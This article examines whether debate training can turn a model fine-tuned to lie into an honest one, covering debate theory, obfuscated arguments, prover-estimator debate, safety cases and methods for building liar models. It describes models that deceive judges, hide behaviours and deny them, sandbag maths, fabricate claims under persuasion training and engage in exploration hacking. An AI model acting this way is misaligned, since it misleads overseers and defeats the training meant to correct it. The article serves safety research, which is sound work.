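# Training a model to lie before debate training: does the reward make it honest?

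## Debate training and the reason to start it from a liar

Debate training is a way to train AI models on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models, the debaters, argue about an answer in front of a judge, which may be a person, another model or a fixed rule. Each debater's reward depends on the judge's verdict, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. Proponents hope that an opponent rewarded for finding faults will expose false answers, so that a debater does best by telling the truth. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

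Most experiments on debate use models that their developers had already trained to be helpful and honest. These experiments can show that debate helps a judge, or that it keeps an honest model honest, but they provide little evidence about whether debate training would make a lying model honest. To test that, researchers can fine-tune a model to argue convincingly for answers it could tell are false, and then put this liar model through debate training.

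### One question and one verdict

For example, two debaters might be asked whether 91 is prime. One debater, the proposer, says yes, arguing that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide 91 and that no other primes need checking. The other, the critic, replies that the proposer skipped 7, and that 7 times 13 is 91. The judge reads both arguments and decides whether to accept the proposer's answer.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) turn the verdict into a number in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a study from Google DeepMind. They use a language model as the judge and ask it for eight separate votes on each debate. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1−r. If two of the eight votes accept that 91 is prime, the proposer gets 0.25 and the critic gets 0.75. But if a careless judge cast six votes for the false answer, the proposer would get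 0.75.

Whether 91 is prime affects this reward only through the judge's decision, made with whatever help the critic gives. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins reward through the judge's errors instead of through better answers or arguments.

### How the reward changes a model

In machine learning terms, a debater is a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to each prompt. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities.

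Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make responses like those in a fixed set of examples more probable. One way to produce a liar is to fine-tune a model on persuasive defences of false answers. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses instead. The model writes several responses, each receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. The reward gradient is the direction in which training changes the weights to raise the expected reward, and training takes many small steps along it. The starting policy is the policy before the first of those steps, including any habits it already has.

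Many training recipes also charge the model for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting policy. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, writes the quantity that training maximises as

expected reward − β · D(π ‖ π_ref),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the trained policy π have moved from those of the reference π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. For an ordinary model the charge is a safeguard against strange text that happens to score well. For a liar model with its own frozen copy as the reference, the same charge makes it costly to stop lying.

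Some recent recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave out the penalty, but the starting policy still matters. Lambert cites a study in which reinforcement learning tended towards solutions close to the original policy when many solutions scored well on a new task. A liar that can win either by becoming honest or by lying a little better may therefore make whichever change is smaller.

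### Who chooses the answer

Debates differ in whether the debaters pick their own side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, assigned sides. One debater had to defend the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question, and the other had to defend the most tempting wrong one. A debater with the wrong answer can improve its score only by defending that answer better. If a model were trained by reinforcement learning on debates like these, it would spend about half of its practice arguing for falsehoods, and the reward could not move it to the true answer because it would not choose its side.

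Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call this assigned-role debate and compare it with open-role debate, in which a debater defends the answer that the same model would choose if simply asked. They also tested a version with no opponent, where a single model chose an answer and argued for it to the judge. The judge was then as easily convinced of wrong choices as of right ones. With an opponent present, the judge did slightly worse on right choices but much better at spotting wrong ones. For a reward to favour true answers, the judge must accept right answers more often than wrong ones, as it did with an opponent present. However, the study measured only the judge's decisions and trained no debaters.

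Debate training can reward a switch from lying to honesty only if the model chooses its own answer. A proposer that calls 91 prime can say on its next attempt that 91 is not prime, and if the judge prefers that answer, training will make the true answer more probable.

The 2026 Google DeepMind experiments give the proposer this freedom. The critic has much less of it because it earns reward only when the judge votes against the proposer. When the proposer's answer is correct, the critic can either concede and lose or invent a fault. Whether debate makes a liar honest is therefore mainly a question about the proposer. Prover–verifier training, a related method in which a prover writes solutions and a verifier learns to tell correct ones from incorrect ones, can go further than debate and reward one role directly for deceiving.

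### Lies and errors

A false answer can be an error or a lie. A model that tells a judge 91 is prime has made an error if it missed the factor 7, but it has lied if it answers "no, 7 times 13" when asked the same question neutrally.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's own belief, made with the intent that someone take it as true, and an inaccuracy as a false belief. They first put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood and record what it states. To find its belief, they then ask it the same thing three times without pressure, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the replies do not agree. Finally, they compare the statement with the belief.

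In their results across 27 models, more training compute went with more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honesty (−0.60). So in any debate experiment, a proposer that gives more correct answers after training may have stopped lying, or it may have become better at arithmetic, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. A more useful measure is the lie rate, the share of answers that are false even though the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally.

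### Why lying is supposed to lose

The case for debate rests on one claim by Irving and colleagues, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". The example of 91 shows why someone might believe this. A proposer who claims that 91 is prime has to hide every factor from the judge, while the critic needs to produce just one, and anybody can check the multiplication.

The authors' own example has more steps. Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who didn't know about the expedited service and stopped listening after Alice's objection would have wrongly picked Alaska, but the exchange eventually reaches a point that the judge can settle. The authors hope that if lies are harder to defend at every step, two debaters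 playing as well as possible will both tell the truth. They say that experiments are needed to find out whether the claim holds in a given setting.

A small experiment tested debate on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Two players saw the whole image and each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen by the two players, the truthful player won 88.9% of the games. That win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit at the start.

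The lies that succeeded were mostly of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. The paper suggests this was because players could reveal only bright pixels, so the truthful player could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. A lie can therefore survive when the rules prevent a player from refuting it or the judge doesn't consider the refutation.

This is decent evidence that honesty can be the winning strategy, but not that a liar would find that strategy. The experimenters decided in advance which player would lie, and a search program chose the pixels, so neither player learned anything from losing.

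Irving and colleagues also acknowledged the worry that rewarding a machine for being convincing sounds like training it to deceive. Part of their answer is that neither debater has to lie. Both choose what to argue for and may even give the same answer, so the rules never reward anyone specifically for fooling the judge. They considered rewarding both debaters for honest conduct, but without an independent test of honesty, the two could agree on a consistent set of lies and share the reward. They also point out that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a system to fool whatever scores it.

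These replies make a fair case that debate is no worse than the alternatives, but they are less reassuring about a model that starts debate training with a habit of lying, because it lies without being forced to. The reward gradient will weaken that habit only if the model's lies lose often enough to a good enough opponent.

### The trouble with honest debaters

Khan and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments supporting debate. Debaters read a short story and argued over a question about it, and judges who had not seen the story picked an answer. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without help, while human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help. The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by sampling many arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate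 because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

Near the end, the paper warns that its debaters had all been trained on human feedback, which leaves models with a tendency to be honest, and that "it is unclear if debate will be a suitable technique for deceptive models".

The warning matters because it affects how to explain the result. Truth may have won because true claims are easier to defend, which is what the theory needs, or partly because these models had had so little practice at defending false ones. Khan and colleagues suggest something similar about single advisers without an opponent. Those advisers started out poor at arguing for wrong answers, and selecting for persuasiveness improved their arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones. Starting with a model already skilled at lying would remove lack of practice as an explanation.

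One attempt to get around the problem did not come off. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, planned to repeat the experiment with a Llama model that had received no fine-tuning at all, ran into technical difficulties and used GPT-4 Turbo instead. Debate helped again, with 33 of 40 questions right against 16 without it, but the caveat stayed where it was. (An untuned model would not have been a trained liar in any case.)

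Kenton and colleagues came closer in 2026 by using reinforcement learning and a proposer prompted to give wrong answers. The proposer learned to disregard the prompt and solve the problems. They call this a relatively mild test and leave learned misbehaviour for later work. A model prompted to give wrong answers can still have all its habits of answering correctly, whereas fine-tuning on lies changes those habits.

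### What could happen to the liar

Debate training could make the liar honest. Each time the proposer claimed that 91 is prime, the critic would point out that 91 is 7 times 13, and the judge would side with the critic. The proposer would eventually say that 91 is not prime, and its lie rate would fall.

Debate training could also produce a better liar. The proposer could keep calling 91 prime but learn to hide the missing factor in a longer argument, or to sound so sure that the judge discounts the critic. The lie success rate, which is the share of the model's lies that a given judge accepts, measures this.

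Debate training could also leave the model much as it was. If every answer the proposer tries is a lie and all of them earn about the same reward, training won't favor any answer over the others. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting policy could have the same effect.

A real run can mix these outcomes. A model may give up lies that a single multiplication exposes but refine those that take a page to refute. Its behavior may also change over time. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to point out lies, so a debater that goes back to lying wins for a while.

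The lie rate can fall without reducing the share of answers in which the judge accepts a lie. Suppose that before training a model lies in 80% of its answers and the judge accepts 30% of those lies, and that after training it lies in 40% and the judge accepts 60%. The lie rate has halved, but the judge accepts a lie in 24% of all answers both before and after training.

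## What theory predicts for a debater that starts out lying

Most of the theory of debate is about debaters that already play as well as they can, and it proves that, under certain assumptions, they would be honest. A model trained to lie starts debate training far from optimal play, and whether it gets there depends on how reinforcement learning changes its behavior. The proofs mostly leave out this process, but simple arithmetic with the reward gradient can predict part of it.

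### Honesty as an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose that whenever a proposer claims that 91 is prime, the critic names the factor 7 and the judge checks the multiplication. A proposer that says "not prime" wins, and it would lose by switching to "prime". The critic can't win by inventing faults in the correct answer, because this judge would reject them, so honesty is an equilibrium. Dominance is a stronger condition. Honesty is a dominant strategy if it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does.

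Neither condition determines where training from a given start will end. If a liar debates the same question against a critic that has never learned to look for factors, the liar wins by calling 91 prime, and training makes that answer more probable. This is not an equilibrium, since the critic would gain by naming 7, but reinforcement learning can reward the critic for naming 7 only after it has tried doing so. Until then, the liar may keep lying and the critic may keep missing the factor. Dominance doesn't help much either, because honesty only ties with lying when the critic is so weak that it loses to both true and false answers.

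Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study this gap mathematically. Earlier theory assumed that both debaters knew the judge's rule for deciding debates. In their model, the debaters know only a set of rules that the judge might be using. In each round they get a new question, propose an answer, argue about it and see the verdict, but they never see the true answer. They are measured by how many wrong answers the proposer gives. For some problems, Lechner and colleagues prove that two debaters that each try to win can't learn the right answers, while two that cooperate can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

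They also find that judging errors can lead to a much larger number of mistakes by the learner. On some problems, the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k misjudged rounds force every learner to make on the order of d times k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, its error rate can fall to the rate of wrong labels, but in debate it may never fall that far.

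These are worst cases, and the learners in them don't begin with a habit of lying. They still show that debate training can fail to find a winning honest strategy when one exists.

### When every argument has a rebuttal

Arguments that honesty wins debates usually assume that someone can always refute a lie and that nobody can convincingly refute the truth. The second assumption may fail if the judge makes mistakes. Abram Demski and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers, worked through the consequences in a forum exchange.

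In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposed a debate in which the judge scores each reply as it arrives. If a reply seems to defeat the previous argument, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Either debater can concede instead of replying. In Demski's example, someone asks how to spend $100. One AI suggests a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The judge finds both replies convincing, so each AI has gained 1 point and lost 2.

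If every dishonest argument has a rebuttal, and opponents find it, a debater who lies gains 1 point and then loses 2. Honest debaters would have no reason to start lying. But Demski accepted that honesty might be only one of many equilibria. If false but persuasive rebuttals also exist for honest arguments, a debater can't know whether honesty is any safer than lying. Challenging a lie is also risky, because the critic gains 1 point if the challenge works and loses 2 if the liar has another convincing reply. The challenge is worth making only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as to draw such a reply. Otherwise the critic does better to concede, which leaves the lie unchallenged.

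Shah argued that no scoring rule can fix this in the worst case, where every argument has a rebuttal. Under Demski's assumptions, honest arguments differ from dishonest ones in that at least some of them have no rebuttal. Without that difference, nothing in the rules favors true statements, and for any honest way of playing there would be an equally good way that sometimes lies. Shah expected such a game to end either with an arbitrary opening claim and an immediate concession, or with endless rebuttals and victory for whoever spoke last. But if false rebuttals run out before the debate ends, the honest player gets the last word and honesty is the only equilibrium.

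Demski agreed, but suggested that honest rebuttals might still be much easier to find. A clever enough opponent could perhaps attack any claim, but one of ordinary skill would find the flaw in a lie long before it found a convincing attack on the truth. Training might then lead to honesty even if perfect players would have no reason to prefer it.

This is a reasonable hope for a model that starts out honest. Its first lies will probably be clumsy and lose, so training will discourage lying before the model gets better at it. A liar model faces fewer obstacles, because its fine-tuning has already taught it the persuasive falsehoods that are supposed to be hard to find. Demski's reply could therefore be right about debate in general but wrong about a liar model.

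### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even a reliable judge can't help if the critic has nothing to show. A factor of 91 is easy to find, but nobody knows an efficient way for ordinary computers to factor the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard procedure, quickly shows that such a number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors.

A proposer can now call the number prime, divide the range of possible factors into ten intervals, and claim that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. When the critic picks an interval, the proposer divides it into ten more and makes the same claim about each, so the critic still can't point to the error. If only one claim is false at each level, a critic that picks at random has a one in a thousand chance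 of picking the false claim three times in a row. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments with human debaters.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the critic's job. The first debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks its argument into subclaims. The second, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then chooses one subclaim, states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. In each round, the prover earns reward if the estimator's old and new probabilities are inconsistent in the direction the prover stated, and larger inconsistencies earn more. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's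 new probabilities.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to guess too, so it will most likely pick a true subclaim, where the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore earns almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

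The paper proves two guarantees about this game. An honest prover with a sufficiently robust argument, in a debate with d levels, can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. And for every prover there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most

(share of correct answers) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error term. A prover that lies on every question would earn no more than η against that estimator.

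The number ρ measures how fragile an argument is. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies find that it works, one wrong study would be enough, and ρ is 50. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in an earlier preprint's definition of this property. The protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish fragile true arguments from fragile false ones.

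For a liar in training, the size of these rewards matters as much as their ranking. With ρ at 4 and three levels, the guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/256, while a single final round can give a reward anywhere between -1 and 1. Honest provers get a higher reward on average, but it may take many debates for the difference to show. The paper's estimate is on the order of ρ^d debates, or 64 here, far fewer than the thousand that random search would need.

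The guarantee against liars also depends on a suitable estimator. The proof builds one by checking whether the prover can tell the estimates from the truth, and correcting the estimates until it can't. This procedure needs the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. The proof shows that a suitable estimator of manageable size exists if each step has few subclaims. It doesn't show whether training would find that estimator.

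The right estimator may also differ from prover to prover. Game theorists call the solution a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower chooses the best response to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for every update of the prover, so that the prover always learns against an estimator that has adapted to it. This seems good advice for any debate training that starts from a liar, because lies that win before the critic has adapted will become more common. It doesn't guarantee success, and a test of prover–estimator debate with language models failed.

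*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims as before. Bob may either show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to contest. Suppose Alice claims that most papers in the literature support her, and marks two-thirds of them as supportive. If at most half actually are, she must have falsely marked at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one of her marked papers at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. If the chance at each level is at least 1/ρ, the chance over d levels is at least 1/ρ^d, and repeating the debate raises the chance of catching a lie.

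Bob's method doesn't depend on how Alice likes to lie, so honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides. The result also holds for each individual question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to train towards than Stackelberg equilibria. That seems right for Bob, since it would have one reliable method to learn instead of a new one for every liar. However, the paper has no training experiments, and Bob would still let Alice's lies through until it learned the method.

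### What a safety case would have to show

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask what a developer would need to prove before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. It rests on four claims:

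1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much from any other policy.
2. Close to such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Starting with a model that lies casts the most doubt on the first claim. Buhl and colleagues distinguish a local equilibrium from a global one, and evidence that training has reached a local one is fairly easy to collect. The developer checks that further training brings little extra reward and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. But a model that has run out of small improvements to its lies might pass the first check, and if its lies are good enough, it might pass the second too. Honesty could earn more reward but be too different from the model's current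 behavior for training to find.

The paper treats exploration hacking as the main danger, in which the model avoids trying some well-rewarded behaviour so that training never reinforces it. It also mentions that training could simply get stuck, and acknowledges that it has no good evidence against this. A model trained to lie could get stuck in this way without having any views about its own training.

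So the safety case requires what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, which is evidence that the debaters aren't missing substantial reward from strategies they haven't tried. Nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees of this kind, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap. One of their suggestions is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it had learned to play well. Another is to draw many answers from a trusted model, keep the best, and estimate how much reward better exploration could have found. The second idea could be quite practical for a liar model, because a researcher can take questions on which the model lies, submit honest answers to the same judge, and see whether they get more reward.

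The second claim is also limited because Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so their bound covers lies and innocent errors together. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can choose among winning arguments to serve a hidden objective, so even a correct verdict may not reveal the debater's other aims.

### Five steps from a lost debate to a changed habit

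All of this theory describes where debate training ought to end up. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) start from the other end and ask how reinforcement learning removes an unwanted behaviour at all. They divide the process into five steps. For a trainer who wants a liar model to stop lying, the steps work as a checklist:

1. Opportunity: the training questions include some on which the model would lie.
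2. Deviation: on those questions, the model sometimes does something else.
3. Reward change: the deviation earns a different reward from the lie, and for honesty to grow, an honest answer must earn more.
4. Update: the training algorithm turns that difference into a change in the model's weights.
5. Generalisation: the change makes lying less likely on other questions as well.

If any step fails, the habit of lying can survive. An ordinary flaw in the setup is enough, even if the model doesn't resist training and has no information about it. A model that lies only about medicine will keep lying if all the training questions are about history. A judge with noisy verdicts may reward an honest answer and a lie about equally. In debate experiments by the same researchers, generalisation was the step that failed.

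They advise using the training records to find out which step is failing, changing the setup at that step, and checking whether the behaviour becomes less common. For the liar model, the trainer could count how many training questions the model lies on, how often it answers those questions honestly, and how the judge's rewards for lies and honest answers compare. After changing the setup, the trainer could check whether honest answers become more common on the same questions, and then on questions that were not in training.

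The checklist can mislead at its second step, which includes lies that the model attempts but tells clumsily. When a judge penalises clumsy lies, training makes them rarer, but the model may replace them with either honest answers or better lies. A trainer who sees clumsy lies disappearing can't yet tell which is happening. Brown and colleagues warn that this kind of pressure can make misbehaviour subtler rather than rarer.

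### A liar with three kinds of answer

A small example with invented numbers shows what decides between them. Suppose that on some set of questions a liar model can do only three things: it answers honestly 1% of the time, lies crudely 95% of the time and lies skilfully 4% of the time. The judge accepts 80% of the honest answers, 20% of the crude lies and 50% of the skilful ones. A win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, so these win rates are also the average rewards.

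Suppose too that the model is a softmax policy, which means that each kind of answer has a score, its logit, and that

π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where π_i is the probability of answer i and z_i is its logit. Raising one logit makes that answer more common at the expense of the others. The average reward is R̄ = Σ_j π_j R_j, and its slope with respect to a single logit is

π_i (R_i − R̄).

The term in brackets is how much better than average the answer does. It is multiplied by π_i because training updates on an answer in proportion to how often the model gives it.

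The average reward at the start is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.218. With a learning rate of 1, the first update raises the honest logit by 0.01 × 0.582 = 0.0058 and the skilled-lying logit by 0.04 × 0.282 = 0.0113. The reward for honesty exceeds the average by about twice as much as the reward for skilled lying does, but the model lies skilfully four times as often as it is honest, so the skilled-lying logit rises about twice as fast.

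If the trainer repeats this update many times, skilled lying becomes more common than crude lying after about 45 steps. Skilled lying peaks at roughly 81% of answers after about 75 steps, when honesty has slowly risen to 9%. Honesty then rises quickly, passes skilled lying after about 105 steps, and eventually accounts for almost all answers.

If a trainer stopped at step 75, the model would lie slightly less often than at the start, but more successfully. Its lie rate would have fallen from 99% to 91%, while the share of its lies that the judge accepts would have risen from 21% to about 47%. The average reward would have risen from 0.22 to 0.50 and would be growing at only about a seventh of its fastest rate, so the trainer could easily mistake this for convergence. Buhl and colleagues face the same problem in telling a local equilibrium from a global one.

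Different win rates lead to different results from the same start:

| Win rates: honest, crude, skilled | First change in logits: honest, crude, skilled | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | +0.0058, −0.0171, +0.0113 | Honest, after a long period of skilled lying |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | +0.0059, −0.0057, −0.0002 | Honest |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 | +0.0057, −0.0323, +0.0266 | Skilled lying |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | No change |

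In the second row, the critic exposes skilled lies as reliably as crude ones, so only honest answers become more likely. In the third, skilled lies win more often than honest answers, so more training only makes the model lie more skilfully. In the last row, the verdicts don't depend on the answers. If honest answers win 80% of the time and crude lies 20%, the honest logit rises faster than the skilled-lie logit from the first step only if skilled lies win less than about 36% of the time. If they win more than that but less than half the time, the judge is right more often than not about every kind of answer, but training can still make the model lie more skilfully for a while.

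In real debate training the win rates would not stay fixed, because the critic also learns. At first it would train almost entirely on crude lies. As skilled lies became common, it would train on more of them, and their win rate might fall. If that rate fell from 0.5 to 0.2 at step 75, the honest logit would start rising by 0.049 per step instead of 0.027, and the skilled-lying logit would begin to fall. A critic that learned more slowly than the proposer would have the opposite effect, which is another reason to give the critic extra updates.

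The example also assumes that each kind of answer has its own logit. In a language model, all answers share billions of weights, so an update to one kind of answer can also raise or lower the logits of the others. The arithmetic is a guide to which way the reward pushes at first, but the number of steps shouldn't be taken literally.

### Too few honest answers to learn from

The calculation above uses the exact average over everything the model might say. Actual training has only samples. Many training methods draw a group of answers to the same question and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. If the model is honest 1% of the time, a group of 8 contains at least one honest answer with probability

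1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7% of the time. If it is honest 0.1% of the time, the figure is 0.8%, or about one group in 125. In all the other groups, the training method can only compare lies with lies. A group of 8 from the liar in the example contains a skilled lie 28% of the time, so training has many more chances to learn that skilled lies beat crude ones than to learn that honesty beats both.

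When all 8 answers in a group earn the same reward, none is above or below the average, so the group doesn't change the weights. With win-or-lose verdicts, all 8 answers would lose in about 14% of the groups in the example. A reward based on several votes, as in Google DeepMind's 2026 debate experiments, would produce fewer of these ties. Clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy, can also reduce the effect of a rare honest success.

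Larger groups help with the sampling problem. If 1% of the model's answers are honest, a group of 64 would include at least one honest answer about 47% of the time. Another remedy is to fine-tune the model on some honest answers before reinforcement learning begins. That would be reasonable for a developer who just wants an honest model, but it would confound an experiment on what the debate reward does to a liar, because part of the honesty would come from the fine-tuning.

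### The price of leaving the liar behind

The penalty for drifting from a reference model can also keep a liar lying. If the reference is the liar itself, with original probabilities π₀, and β is again the price of moving, the best policy in the three-answer example gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀ · exp(R/β).

Training shifts probability toward answers with higher reward, starting from the lying model's probabilities. Honest answers start out 95 times rarer than crude lies but get 0.6 more reward, so they become more common than crude lies only if exp(0.6/β) is greater than 95. This requires β to be below 0.6/ln 95, or about 0.13.

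Near that threshold, small changes in β greatly change how often the best policy is honest. At β = 0.2, it is honest in 15% of its answers and lies crudely in 71%. At β = 0.1 it is honest in 70%, and at β = 0.05 in about 99%. The judge, the critic and the win rates are the same in all three cases. If the liar had started out honest only 0.1% of the time, still with 95% crude lies, honesty would overtake crude lying only at β below about 0.088. An answer that had zero probability under the liar would stay at zero for any β.

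The result at β = 0.2 is also the best that training could reach with unlimited exploration, and a real run might stop well short of it. So if the model still lies after debate training, the penalty may simply have been too high, even if the debate rewarded honesty as intended. Using the model from before the lying fine-tuning as the reference would avoid this problem. But the penalty would then pull the model back towards honesty by itself, so a lower lie rate would no longer be evidence about the debate reward.

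## How a liar model is built and how often its lies win before training

The win rates in the three-answer example were invented. In a real experiment, win rates depend on how good the model's lies are and how well the judge catches them, and researchers can measure both before debate training begins. They first need a model that lies. A model that gives false answers may only be mistaken, or its own argument may reveal the lie.

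### Ways to build a liar

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) takes questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, and pairs each with a wrong but plausible answer, giving at most 800 examples. It then tests whether the effect carries over to other fields, using questions on seven subjects from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Short answers like these teach a model to state falsehoods but not to defend them, and a debater has to do both. One of the liar models that Brown and colleagues built produces convincing step-by-step reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, without revealing that the error is deliberate.

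In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to mislead users on chosen topics and stay accurate on others. Results were mixed when a model had to keep up the deception over several turns of conversation, which could be a problem in debates with more than one round.

Another method is to tell a model to mislead, collect what it writes, and fine-tune it on those outputs without the instruction. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used this method at the UK AI Security Institute to train 13 models with hidden behaviours. One type deliberately does badly on maths questions in English but answers normally in any other language. For each model, they wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction given before the user's question, that described the behaviour and how to deny it. Another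 model wrote about 2,000 questions, some meant to trigger the behaviour and others that were similar but shouldn't trigger it. The original model answered these with the system prompt in place, along with ordinary trivia questions it was meant to answer normally. A third model lightly edited the answers, and the researchers then fine-tuned the original model on them without the system prompt.

The resulting model lies without being instructed to. This matters for debate training because the prompted proposer in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments learned to disregard its prompt, and this model has no prompt to disregard. But Cooney and colleagues warn that such a model probably still resembles one following a prompt, and that lying that arose in a different way might look different inside the model.

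Researchers can also select messages for persuasiveness. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a model reads several candidate messages, scores each from 0 to 100 on how strongly it pushes the model toward the target answer, and picks the one with the highest score. The prompt includes an instruction not to check facts. Selection alone doesn't change the weights of the model that wrote the messages. To turn that model into a lasting liar, researchers would have to fine-tune it on the selected messages or use preference training, which makes the better response in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable.

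Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured what each of these steps adds. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with most of its refusals removed, but it still refused to make texts more persuasive until they fine-tuned it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments and applied preference training. In a test with 835 people and ten political questions, fine-tuning on arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained model, and preference training added only 0.03. Preference training may have added little because its preference pairs came from the same arguments as the fine-tuning. The study tested persuasion on political opinions rather than lying, but it suggests that fine-tuning on good examples accounts for most of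 the gain, at least in a small model.

A model can also learn to make false claims without seeing any false examples. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models act as prosecutors in historical London trials, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prosecutor for raising a juror model's belief that the defendant was guilty. When the juror's initial belief in guilt was 10%, the prosecutor went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six after 100 training steps.

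### What the liar still knows

Fine-tuning a model on falsehoods doesn't always make it lie. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, as Cooney and colleagues point out, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of publicly available models trained to have hidden behaviours, and for most they found little evidence of the beliefs that would make the models' statements lies.

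In one such family, the model is meant to believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and deny knowing it. Cooney and colleagues tested the belief indirectly, for example by asking for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, in which the verb form reveals the speaker's gender. An earlier model that should have taken the user for a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. Their own models acted on the intended belief 60% of the time when built on one base model and 78% when built on a newer one.

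In debate experiments, a neutral question can also show what the model believes, but not if fine-tuning has taught the model to answer falsely everywhere. The model will then answer the neutral question falsely too, so none of its false answers will count as lies and its measured lie rate will be zero. Researchers can avoid this by including ordinary questions with honest answers in the fine-tuning, so that the model lies in debates but not elsewhere. They can also use the model's answers from before the fine-tuning as a stand-in, though the fine-tuning may have damaged what it knew. Brown and colleagues restricted one experiment to questions that the model in training could answer correctly when asked directly.

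A model can also lose knowledge during later training. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor models fabricated claims from the trials and asked whether each was true, both outside the trial and in the middle of it. Versions from later in training were worse at recognising the same fabrications, and the models made more mistakes during a trial than outside it. Some of the false claims were therefore errors rather than lies by the time the model made them.

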